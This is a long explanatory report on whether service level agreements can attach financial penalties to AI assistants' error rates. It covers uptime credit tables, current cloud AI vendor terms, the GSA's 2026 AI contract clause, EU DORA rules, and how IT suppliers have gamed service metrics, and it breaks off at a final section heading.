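# Service level agreements with financial penalties for the behaviour of AI systems

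## What a service level agreement is and how one could cover AI behaviour

A service level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract that states measured standards of service and what happens if the supplier misses them. Businesses use SLAs when they rent storage, computing power or a whole IT department from an outside firm. Each standard combines a measure with a target, which is the level the supplier promises to reach. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) gives the example of a response time below 50 milliseconds. When the supplier misses a target, the customer usually receives a service credit, an agreed reduction in its bill.

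Most such targets concern whether a service is running and how fast it responds. Vendors now sell AI systems that answer customers' questions and carry out tasks, and buyers of these systems care at least as much about whether the answers are right. It is an open question whether vendors can promise right answers in the same way, with a financial penalty for missing the target.

### An uptime clause, part by part

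Uptime is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service works. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage Service Level Agreement (SLA)* covers a service that stores customers' files. For every five minutes of the calendar month, Google calculates an error rate by dividing the number of valid requests that end in a server failure code by the number of all valid requests. Uptime is 100% minus the average of those rates, and the target for standard storage in a single region is 99.9%. Because the average covers the whole month, an afternoon of failures may lower uptime only slightly.

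A credit table then sets the amount of money due for the shortfall. AWS's *Amazon S3 Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers a rival storage service, has the same target and bands and differs only in the lowest band.

| Monthly uptime | Total outage that would produce it in a 30-day month | Google Cloud credit on a $100,000 bill | AWS credit on a $100,000 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | up to 43 minutes | none | none |
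| 99.0% to under 99.9% | 43 minutes to 7.2 hours | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 95.0% to under 99.0% | 7.2 to 36 hours | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| under 95.0% | more than 36 hours | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Suppose a complete outage of about three and a half hours reduces uptime to 99.5%, below the promised 99.9%. The credit is 10% of $100,000, so the customer pays $10,000 less on later bills. The credit would be the same if uptime were 99.89%, and the same whether the outage cost the customer nothing or half a million dollars.

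The rest of the clause limits what the customer can collect. Google owes nothing for errors caused by factors outside its reasonable control, by the customer's or a third party's software or hardware, or by misuse. A customer that does not notify Google within 30 days forfeits the credit. AWS requires a formal request with the dates and times of each incident and the customer's own logs. Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Run Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, which covers a service that runs customers' programs, the customer must also send log files, and Google settles any dispute itself, in good faith, using its own records and other available information.

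The cap is the most a vendor can have to pay, often a share of the fees. Google's cap is half of the month's bill for the affected service, paid as a credit against future use. Both companies make the credit the sole remedy, so the customer can claim nothing else for the missed target.

### Credits, damages and penalties

A customer without an SLA can still claim damages under ordinary contract law for any loss it can prove the breach caused. It may also have a warranty, which is a promise that the product has some quality, for example that software will work as its manual describes. According to Chambers' *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (2025), a supplier that breaks a warranty typically has to repair the defect and pay damages. Missed service levels typically lead to credits, which the supplier can sometimes earn back, and to a right to end the contract. To collect a credit, the customer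 only has to show that the service fell below the agreed level that month, without proving any loss.

Liquidated damages are a sum that the contract sets as compensation for a given breach, payable without proof of the actual loss. Carlton Fields' *Understanding the Purpose, Limitations, and Benefits of a Liquidated Damages Clause* gives the example of $1,000 for each day that a building project runs late. In contract law, a penalty is a sum for breach so excessive that a court will not enforce it. In everyday speech, people use the word for any payment that follows a missed target, so Thompson Coburn's *Why service level agreements are key for provider longevity and customer satisfaction* advises drafters to keep it out of the contract and to set the credit near the value that the customer lost.

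SCL's *The Law relating to Service Credits* (2016), an account of English law, describes two ways of drafting service credits: as liquidated damages, or as a price adjustment, under which the customer pays less because it received less. The choice affects what else the customer can claim. Credits drafted as liquidated damages are normally the whole remedy for that failure unless the contract provides otherwise. With a price adjustment, many lawyers used to think that a missed target was not a breach, so the customer could not claim damages, until two Supreme Court judges remarked in 2015 that a damages claim could in principle remain open. The Australian law firm Mallesons takes the opposite default, that the customer keeps its other rights unless the contract makes credits the sole and exclusive remedy. A customer that wants to be able to claim more than the credit should therefore make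 sure the contract expressly allows it.

Fixed sums, known as liquidated damages, are most useful where loss is real but hard to prove. In US government purchasing, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.501 Policy* (2026) permits them only where late performance would probably cause damage and the amount would be difficult or impossible to estimate accurately or prove. The rate must be a reasonable forecast of the harm and may not be a punishment. For private parties, Carlton Fields adds that an agreed figure saves the cost of arguing about loss and lets both sides know in advance what they could pay or receive.

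### The same clause for an AI assistant

In an invented example, an insurer pays a vendor $100,000 a month for an assistant that answers 50,000 policyholder questions a month, or $2 an answer. The vendor promises that at most 2% of answers, or 1,000 a month, will contain a material error.

The loss from a wrong answer is hard to prove, which is a reason to agree a fixed sum. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant wrongly tells a policyholder that her home insurance covers flooding. She may never have a flood, or she may have one next winter, having bought no other cover, and sue. She may also notice the mistake and ring the call centre, which takes up twenty minutes of an employee's time. To claim ordinary damages from the supplier, the insurer would have to follow up hundreds of such cases and show what each one cost.

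Practising lawyers have started to recommend terms of this kind. Vendors' usual terms cover only availability, so Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) proposes error rates and accuracy rates as contract measures for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* suggests a duty to pause or retrain a model that gives harmful or biased results, even if it is technically available.

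The parties can keep the uptime clause's calendar month, credit table, cap and sole-remedy term in the insurer's contract and negotiate only the numbers. The measure and the exclusions need more work.

A computer can count failed storage requests because each one returns a failure code. A wrong answer about flood cover returns a success code, so a person or another program has to read and judge it. The same question may also have several right answers. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) defines correct behaviour for an agent as a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person, and pairs it with a grading procedure that returns pass, fail or indeterminate. Song counts an indeterminate grade as a failure under safety rules and excludes it from the calculation under quality rules.

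How undecided answers are counted can determine whether the vendor owes a penalty for the month. Suppose graders check all 50,000 of the insurer's answers, find 750 clear errors and cannot decide on another 500. Counting the undecided answers as errors gives an error rate of 2.5%, which misses the vendor's target, while excluding them gives a rate of 1.5%, which meets it.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) gives some idea of how demanding 2% is. Roig tested 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on questions about supplied documents, including trap questions about people or details that the documents did not contain. With 32,000 tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one), the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of the trap questions, and other strong models to between 5% and 7%. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested exceeded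 10%. Today's best models are newer than these, and trap questions are a harsher test than a policyholder's ordinary post, so the figures do not predict the insurer's error rate. But they suggest that an error rate means little without a description of the material the assistant has to work through. Roig also knew the correct answer to each question because the test documents were generated from a database of known facts, whereas the insurer has no answer key for policyholders' questions.

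### Variation, change and the customer's own part

A model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model was asked 1,000 times for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman, at the setting where it always picks its highest-scoring next token. It produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so an answer that varies is not necessarily wrong. The texts differed because the number of requests handled together varied with server load, which changed the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When the researchers removed this effect, all 1,000 texts were identical, but processing was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model,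 a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

A vendor could accept that tradeoff and still not have a repeatable assistant. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other sources of variation, including retrieved documents, the system's memory of the conversation, and live databases. In the paper's customer-support example, the same message might lead to a clarifying question in one run, an account check in another and a referral to a human in a third. Even a perfectly repeatable assistant can repeat a mistake. The vendor therefore has to promise a rate over many answers, and the measured rate will vary somewhat from month to month even when nobody has changed anything.

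A promise about an AI system's behaviour has to cover the deployed configuration, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and data, because design choices around the model can greatly affect what the system does. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sort the same 1,000 customer comments into themes. Giving the system a lasting set of themes to work from reduced the variation in themes between runs by 86% to 88%, with no change to the model.

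That configuration changes over time. In Song's account, most changes to an agent's behaviour originate outside the team that runs it, such as when a provider retires a model version, someone revises a policy, or a data source changes its format. Jouneaux and Cabot found that existing formal languages for writing SLAs do not handle such drift or uncertainty in measurement, and they designed a notation that can express both. The parties can use it to record an agreed number, but deciding what that number should measure is harder because, according to Jouneaux and Cabot, people in the field had not agreed on what quality means for an AI agent.

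The customer also affects the assistant's answers. If the insurer raises the excess on its home policy but leaves the old policy document in the assistant's library, the assistant may correctly quote the old figure and give the policyholder a materially wrong answer for which the vendor is hardly to blame. A storage company can exclude faults in the customer's software and still guarantee most of its service. But the insurer's documents and instructions go into nearly every answer the assistant gives, so a loosely worded exclusion for "customer materials" could excuse almost any error. With no exclusion at all, the vendor would owe penalties for errors caused by the insurer's outdated documents.

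### The firms behind one answer

The vendor often does not make the model either. The usual chain runs:

model developer → vendor → customer → end user

The model developer trains the model. The vendor builds a service on it, and may be the same firm as the developer. The customer, here the insurer, deploys the service, and the end user is the policyholder who reads the answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain under slightly different names and compares what each party knows. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use the models. The firms in the middle adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The customer knows the most about how the model is used, but may never hear of weaknesses that the developer or vendor has already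 found.

Each contract in this chain covers only the two firms that sign it, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work on how little a firm can see beyond its own contract partners. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) add in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modular parts and spare capacity that help firms elsewhere isolate and correct faults. The insurer's SLA binds only the vendor. If the developer replaces the model and the error rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, the vendor owes the credit for a change it did not choose, and it bears that cost itself unless it has a matching promise from the developer. The policyholder who got the wrong answer is not a party to the contract and receives none of the credit.

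The vendor's promise must meet three conditions to work. It must be measurable, which requires a way of counting material errors that the insurer and the vendor both accept and can afford. It must be enforceable, so that a court would order the vendor to pay if it refused. It must also change the vendor's conduct. If the credit costs the vendor less than fixing the assistant would, the insurer pays less that month but its policyholders keep getting wrong answers.

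## Reading what AI vendors promise today

AI vendors already promise measured levels of uptime and, for some customers, speed, and they give credits when they miss them. In their general terms, they disclaim any assurance about answer quality. Some sellers of customer-service assistants charge only for the conversations that the assistant resolves, which comes closer to a promise about results. Even the US government, which has far more bargaining power than an insurer, sets no error rate in its standard AI clause. The clause, in force since October 2026, does include duties about accuracy and about changes to the model.

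### Uptime and speed

Amazon Bedrock gives AWS's customers access to AI models from several developers. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) commits AWS to commercially reasonable efforts to reach monthly uptime of 99.9% in each region. As with storage, AWS averages the results of five-minute intervals over the month. A request counts as failed only if it returns a 500 error code, which signals a fault on the server.

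A wrong answer therefore counts as a success. If the insurer's assistant ran on Bedrock and got all 50,000 of a month's questions wrong, uptime would still be 100% as long as every reply arrived, and AWS would owe nothing.

AWS also counts any five minutes without a request as fully available, which helps AWS meet its target when customers use the service for only part of the day. If policyholders write only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., they need the assistant for 300 hours in a 30-day month. A complete outage of 43 minutes takes up 0.24% of those hours but only 0.1% of the month, so AWS still meets its target.

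The exclusions are broader than those for storage. Besides outside causes and the customer's own equipment, AWS excludes problems caused by not following the best practices in Bedrock's documentation. It also excludes problems that arise when underlying software makes a model crash repeatedly or stop working, which a customer might have expected to be the main risk the SLA covered.

To collect a credit, the customer must open a support case by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. The case must list every five-minute interval with less than full availability and include the customer's own logs of the errors. Unless the customer's main agreement provides otherwise, this credit is the sole remedy for any "unavailability, non-performance, or other failure" to provide the service. AWS could argue that a stream of wrong answers is "non-performance". If it won, the customer's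 only remedy would be the credit, which wrong answers cannot trigger.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud on similar terms. *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans* (2026), by the licensing consultancy Redress Compliance, sets out those terms.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime target | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Credit for uptime below 99.9% | 10% of the month's charge | 10% of the month's charge |
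| Credit for uptime below 99.0% | 25% | 25% |
| Credit for uptime below 95.0% | 100% | 25% |
| Deadline for a claim | end of the second billing cycle after the incident | two months after the end of the billing month |
| What the customer must supply | availability in each affected five minutes, and error logs | description, time and duration of the incident, number and location of affected users, and attempts to resolve it at the time |
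| Speed target | none in the SLA | yes, on reserved capacity |

Customers can easily miss the last item in an Azure claim, a record of their attempts to resolve the outage. According to Redress Compliance, a customer that did not open a support case during the outage has no such record and will probably lose its claim. In two of the firm's reviews, the deadline passed before anyone had gathered the evidence.

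OpenAI and Microsoft also promise speed to customers that reserve capacity. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, a large customer buys a set number of tokens per minute for at least 30 days. For GPT-5.5, 50,000 tokens per minute cost $750 a day. The customer gets a 99.9% uptime target and a speed target of "99% > 50 tokens per second" for GPT-5.5, or 100 tokens per second for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI calculates speed from the median request in each five-minute period, so up to half of the requests can be slower without affecting the result.

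Microsoft measures speed on reserved capacity in the same way. Its target is also 50 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, but 25 for the older GPT-4o. At 25 tokens per second, a 600-token answer takes 24 seconds and still meets the target.

These speed targets take much the same form that a promise about errors would. The vendor accepts that the model's performance varies, chooses a statistic that summarises many requests, and sets a different level for each model. It can do this easily for speed because software records how long every reply takes, whereas no comparable tool records whether a reply is right.

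It is less clear whether Microsoft loses any money when it misses a speed target. Redress Compliance advises buyers to ask Microsoft to name the credit in writing and, if Microsoft cannot, to draft a clause with a 10% credit. It also advises attaching to the contract the list of speed targets as it stood on the day of signing. Otherwise, if Microsoft retired a model, the customer could end up on one with a lower target.

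The consultancy argues that customers negotiate over the wrong number. One of its founders ran between 12 and 18 reviews of Azure OpenAI contracts in 2024 and 2025. In every one, the customer had spent most of its negotiating time on the 99.9% uptime figure. Yet every incident that did measurable damage to a customer's business was a slowdown in a service that was still answering. This is a small sample from a firm that sells negotiating advice, and it concerns speed more than accuracy. But an uptime clause wouldn't cover an outbreak of wrong answers either, because the service would still be answering.

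To guard against a fall in quality, Redress Compliance recommends keeping the service on a fixed version of the model and testing any new version before switching. OpenAI's Scale Tier allows this, since customers buy capacity for one specific "snapshot" of a model. A fixed version protects the customer from an unannounced replacement until the developer retires that version, but it does not correct the errors the version already makes.

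Standard terms like these give the insurer's vendor no matching promise about errors from its own supplier. Suppose the vendor spends $20,000 a month on Bedrock. AWS credits it $5,000 if Bedrock is down for eight hours, but nothing if a model on Bedrock starts making more mistakes. A careful vendor will therefore either charge for taking on that risk or set a target well above the error rate it expects.

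### What the general terms disclaim

General terms of use govern whatever an SLA does not cover. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat offer to consumers in the EU, excluding services for businesses. They saved 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025 and drew up 59 questions, including whether the terms described the service's quality and gave any assurance about it.

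Two of four annotators independently read each service's terms. In 57 cases only one of them reported a piece of information, and in 29 cases they reported different information. A colleague with experience of legal terms then went back to the documents with each pair until they agreed. So many disagreements among trained readers suggest that an ordinary customer would struggle to understand the terms.

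None of the six services clearly described its features, and none described the quality of the service or gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability. All six disclaimed warranties, and paying subscribers received no more assurance than free users.

All the providers promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms, but they reserved the right to change the service without notice, so they could replace the model without warning. The terms made users solely responsible for the outputs, and none of the providers accepted liability for them. Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot carry that responsibility, because they do not control the model, cannot see the provider's instructions to it, and get no guidance on how their own inputs affect the result.

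The lack of any description of the service matters as much as the disclaimers. A customer claiming for bad service has to point to a standard that the service failed to meet. If the contract does not state what the assistant can do or how often it should be right, a court has little to compare the answers with, even if it sets the disclaimer aside. An SLA with a 2% error target would supply that standard, whatever payment the parties attached to it.

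The study does not cover the terms that large companies negotiate. An insurer that pays $100,000 a month would not accept consumer terms unchanged. Pandit and colleagues argue that the six sets of terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, where fairness depends on good faith and on whether there is a significant imbalance between the parties. Those rules protect consumers. A business has less legal protection against poor terms, so it usually has to get that protection into the contract.

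### Paying only for resolved conversations

Some vendors of customer-service assistants tie their price to results. Intercom launched its assistant, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 for each conversation it resolved. Zendesk, a competitor, announced in 2024 that it would also charge per resolution for its AI agents. Intercom has since also advertised a guarantee worth up to $1 million.

With a price per resolution, the vendor earns nothing for a conversation in which the assistant fails and passes the customer to an employee. Unlike with a service credit, the buyer does not have to notice a missed target, collect logs or file a claim before a deadline.

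Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. This definition is a problem because a customer who leaves without asking may have got what they needed, but may also have given up or believed a wrong answer.

In the invented example, the policyholder who is wrongly told she is covered for flooding has no reason to ask anything else. Suppose the insurer paid $2 for each resolved question instead of its monthly fee, and 900 of the 1,000 policyholders who got wrong answers in a month left satisfied. The insurer would pay $1,800 for those wrong answers. If the assistant had said it was unsure and passed the same 900 people to the call centre, the vendor would have earned nothing from them.

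Payment by resolution therefore rewards a vendor for keeping conversations away from the buyer's staff. Many buyers want that. Where customers can tell at once whether an answer worked, as with a password reset, their silence is fairly good evidence that it did. Silence is poor evidence in insurance, where a policyholder may discover a mistake only when she makes a claim. A guaranteed resolution rate has the same weakness because it depends on the same count, so the insurer would still need a separate measure of errors.

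### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the US government's purchasing. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for the AI systems that federal agencies buy. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) dealt mostly with data and ownership but also set duties for how the AI system behaves. Contractors objected, and *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026) invited comments on a revised draft from 17 June to 3 August.

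More than 75 comments followed. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version, which GSA released in late September and put into effect on 19 October. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own purchasing regulation. The policy applies until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

The duties about behaviour changed considerably between drafts. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the first two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

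| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which contracts | those in which a contractor supplies or uses AI | those in which a large language model processes government data, with exceptions | those in which the government buys a product with such a model as a material feature |
| Truthful answers | contractor makes "commercial efforts" to ensure them | contractor must ensure them | contractor makes "reasonable efforts" towards them |
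| Ideological neutrality | part of the same duty | part of the same duty | mostly removed |
| Right to suspend use | until the contractor has dealt with performance problems | the same | at any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | contracting officer sets a cap in advance | capped at 25% of the affected order |

#### Reasonable efforts on factual answers

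Under the final clause, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model so that it responds to factual questions and prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The same sentence also requires acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, but it is unclear whether "reasonable efforts" qualifies this duty too. If it does not, a single overconfident answer could be a breach.

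Under the insurer's contract, an error rate of 2.5% misses the 2% target, however hard the vendor tried. Under a duty of reasonable efforts, compliance depends on what the vendor did. A vendor with a 5% error rate may have complied if it tested the assistant properly and fixed what it could, while one with a 1% error rate may be in breach if it knew of an easily corrected fault and didn't fix it.

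This can be fairer to a vendor that builds on somebody else's model. It also makes a breach harder to prove, because the buyer has to show what the vendor did when designing and configuring the system, and the vendor holds most of those records. AWS also promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" for Bedrock, but it owes the credit whenever eligible uptime falls below 99.9%, however hard it tried. GSA's clause has no similar threshold that could trigger a payment.

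#### Notice of changes and access to the next model

Contractors must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that increases bias, weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its answers less truthful, or worsens its performance. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) adds that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm it found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the government may learn of it only after users have encountered it.

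The insurer can tolerate a week's delay. The assistant answers about 11,700 questions in seven days, so a rise in the error rate from 1.5% to 2.5% would produce about 117 extra wrong answers before the notice arrived. The larger risk is that the vendor does not identify the change for months. A duty to report degradation does little unless the vendor also has to look for it. GSA's March draft called for regular evaluation of the system's outputs against verified factual sources, the kind of check that would reveal a problem.

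Before it replaces or discontinues a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the successor alongside it. The overlap period is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The government can then put the same questions to both models and compare the answers before it depends on the new one.

This right is weaker when the contractor does not control the model. If another company retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days of hearing it and use best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The March draft had no such exception. Zava gives a current example of how long customers may have. On 30 September 2026, the model developer Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 models on 30 November. A contractor that took three weeks to find and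 configure a replacement could still have offered the full 30 days, but one that took five weeks could not.

#### The government's own tests

The government may run automated tests of the system with its own questions, checking for truthfulness, bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. According to Zava, the tests cover the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, and the contractor must use best efforts to provide the tools for running them.

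Under the June draft, the government could run these tests unannounced and keep its questions secret unless it relied on the results to take action against the contractor for biased AI. Secrecy makes it harder for a contractor to tune a system to the test, but also harder to check a disputed result, so disclosing the questions before any penalty is a sensible compromise.

The clause does not set a pass mark. If a test finds that 8% of the answers are false, the government has useful evidence, but the contractor can reply that it made reasonable efforts and that the questions were unusually hard. In the insurer's contract, the parties would have agreed in advance how to choose the questions and what result misses the target.

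Another provision could help to settle who caused an error. The contractor must give the government a summary of the steps the system took and the sources it retrieved, to the extent that the system records them. In the insurer's case, such a record might trace an incorrect excess figure to the outdated policy document in the assistant's library. The clause states that the summary is not a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning, so it is better evidence of which document the assistant used than of why it misread one.

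#### Suspension and costs

The government can suspend use of the model at any time if it is dissatisfied. The final version broadened this right by dropping the words about waiting until the contractor had dealt with the problem. Suspension is quick and does not require proof of a breach, but it is an awkward response to a modest rise in errors because the government loses the use of the system.

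The clause gives a figure only for a payment due when the contract is terminated. If the government terminates for cause, it can recover the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the affected order. For a $1.2 million order, the same size as a year of the insurer's contract, the contractor would pay at most $300,000. The payment could be much less because it covers only actual removal costs, and it is due only after a failure serious enough to end the contract. A contractor whose system is somewhat less accurate than it should be, month after month, pays nothing under this provision.

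#### What industry objected to and what it won

Many of the firms that sell AI to the government did not build the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such firms could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose how it reached an answer. The proposed clause would override conflicting commercial terms, but it could not make a developer cooperate. The association therefore asked the General Services Administration (GSA) to excuse contractors for breaches caused by a developer's refusal to cooperate, and to require only commercially reasonable efforts wherever a duty depended on the developer.

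The argument is reasonable, because a penalty cannot make a firm improve something it does not control. But the government has a contract with the contractor and usually none with the developer. If the contractor is excused whenever the developer is at fault, nobody owes the government anything for a bad model. The contractor can also choose between models, test them, add checks around them and bargain with the developer, all better than the agency that uses the finished product can.

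GSA partly accommodated contractors by replacing the flat duty to ensure truthful answers with a duty to make reasonable efforts. According to Will, contractors remain responsible for carrying out the clause but now have to use best efforts to vet their AI suppliers. The law firm Wiley adds in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and document how it checked its subcontractors. A contractor's compliance therefore depends partly on how carefully it supervised its suppliers and subcontractors.

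Another dispute concerned behaviours that nobody could define. The drafts required a model to follow "unbiased AI principles", which included not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogma". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to this requirement or to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA removed most of the language on the principles, but an executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow them, and contractors must supply related documents on request.

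*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Her complaint applies to any contract about behaviour, because a vendor cannot price a promise or organise its work around it if the buyer decides afterwards what it covers.

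Contractors also won changes on scope and liability. BSA, a software industry group, had complained that the draft did not make clear which products it covered, and the final clause no longer applies to AI that a contractor uses only internally. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the cap on decommissioning costs among the June additions, along with a requirement that the government give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it terminates for cause. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the June revisions but asked for a phased start and for relief from duties that developers of open-weight models could not carry out. The final version exempts fully open models, whose developers also publish their code and data, from some of the rules on foreign control, but it does not exempt models with only their weights published.

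Most of these concessions reduced what a contractor could owe or loosened its duties. GSA kept the rights that let the government find out how a system behaves, including the tests, the seven-day notice and access to successor models. Zava recommends that private buyers copy that structure when they renew a contract, without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. An insurer that did so would have most of the evidence needed to enforce a 2% error target, but it would still have to negotiate the target and the payment.

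### European rules for financial firms

An insurer in the EU has a further reason to ask for numbers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology. Article 30 requires every contract they have with a technology supplier to include a clear description of the service and its service levels, and termination rights.

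If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also contain precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets, so that the firm can monitor the supplier and have problems corrected without undue delay. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet those targets. The firm must have the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving the service.

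Whether an assistant that answers policyholders' questions is critical or important depends on how the insurer uses it. An assistant that explains office hours probably is not, while one that handles claims may well be. Article 30 does not require service credits or specify which aspects of performance the targets must cover, so an insurer could write a contract with precise targets for uptime and response time and none for wrong answers. It would then have to explain to its supervisor how those targets let it monitor a service whose main risk is giving policyholders false information.

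## Learning from IT suppliers that met their targets without solving the problem

An insurer that set targets for uptime and response time but none for wrong answers would repeat a familiar mistake from IT outsourcing. Companies and governments have bought help desks, networks and call centres under SLAs for decades, and some suppliers have reported good results while their users kept complaining. People in the trade call this the watermelon effect, because the monthly report is green on the outside while the service inside is red. The evidence for it is uneven. Some comes from government auditors, courts and a mathematical study, and some only from people who run service desks.

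### How a service desk can stop the clock without helping

A service desk is the team that employees contact when their computers fail. Software logs each request as a ticket and usually runs two clocks on it. The response clock stops when the desk first replies, and the resolution clock stops when the desk marks the ticket as resolved. The contract sets a time limit for each, with shorter limits for urgent tickets.

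Both clocks depend on what the desk enters in the software, so the desk can stop or slow them without helping the user:

- An automatic reply stops the response clock within seconds, although nobody has read the ticket.
- The desk closes a ticket after suggesting a fix, without checking that it worked. If the user complains again, a new ticket starts with a new clock.
- The desk asks the user a question and sets the ticket to "waiting for customer", which pauses the resolution clock.
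- The desk downgrades an urgent ticket to normal, which replaces a limit of a few hours with one of several days.

In the invented example below, the desk must reply within 15 minutes, resolve urgent tickets within 4 hours and resolve normal ones within 72 hours. All four users reported urgent problems and got an automatic reply within a minute.

| Problem | What the desk did | Time on the resolution clock | Limit | Time the user was stuck |
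|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop will not start | fixed it | 3 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Cannot log in | closed the ticket with a link that did not help; fixed the problem after a new ticket the next day | 3 hours, twice | 4 hours | 27 hours |
| Shared files missing | asked a needless question and paused the clock for 45 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | 48 hours |
| Payroll program fails | downgraded the ticket to normal | 60 hours | 72 hours | 60 hours |

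The supplier solved only one of the four problems within the four hours allowed for an urgent problem, and users were stuck for an average of 34.5 hours. It can still report that it answered and resolved all five tickets on time.

Each of these steps also has an honest use. A desk can't repair a laptop whose owner is on holiday, and users do mark trivial requests as urgent, so abuse is hard to spot from a single ticket. Service-desk managers often describe these tactics, but their accounts aren't enough to show how common they are.

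IT suppliers have a reasonable argument for promising how soon they will answer rather than how soon they will resolve the problem. They control how quickly their staff pick up the phone, but a repair may depend on a software maker or on the customer. An AI assistant, however, replies within seconds whether it is right or wrong, so its response time is almost useless for measuring whether it helped.

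### Why the last 20% of callers can wait so long

Call centres often promise to answer a percentage of calls within a set time, such as 80% within 20 seconds. In *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, Milner and Olsen (2008) studied a centre that served some clients under contracts like this and others without a contract. The centre gave contract clients' calls priority only in off-peak hours, when priority mattered least. They used a mathematical approximation of a call centre to show that this was rational under the contracts.

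A call centre can meet a daily target for answering calls quickly and still leave many callers waiting at busy times. For example, a bank's call centre might promise to answer 80% of each day's calls within 20 seconds. If it receives 600 calls in quiet hours and 400 in busy hours, it must answer 800 in time. If it answers all 600 quiet-hour calls in time, it needs to do the same for only 200 of the busy-hour calls. The other 200 callers can wait half an hour without any breach.

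Meanwhile the call centre can assign its busy-hour staff to clients without a contract. Olsen explains in Washington University in St. Louis' *Some phone agreements have a catch* (2005) that serving these pay-as-you-go clients well may bring in more revenue or persuade them to sign a contract. Clients with a contract can then get worse service than if they had never signed one.

The same arithmetic applies within a single queue. Once a caller has waited 21 seconds, the centre has missed the limit for that call, and answering it next does not help the centre reach 80%. A caller who has waited 15 seconds can still count as a success, so a centre that cared only about its target would answer newer callers first and leave the late ones until no newer callers were waiting.

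Milner and Olsen suggest other forms of contract that do not lead to this behaviour. According to Washington University in St. Louis, these could benefit the customer greatly without placing an undue burden on the call centre. *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements* (Baron and Milner, 2009) analyses a related remedy, measuring performance over shorter periods. If the bank's centre also had to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds during the busy hours, it could neglect at most 80 busy-hour callers instead of 200. A charge for every minute a caller waits would protect those 80 as well, because the penalty for a late call would keep growing.

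The insurer's 2% target has the same weakness. It allows 1,000 errors a month, however they are distributed among topics. If 5,000 of the 50,000 questions concern claims, the assistant could get a fifth of those wrong and everything else right, and the vendor would owe nothing. This could happen without the vendor planning it, because claims questions may be the hardest and the target gives the vendor no reason to improve those answers.

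### Why effort follows the payment

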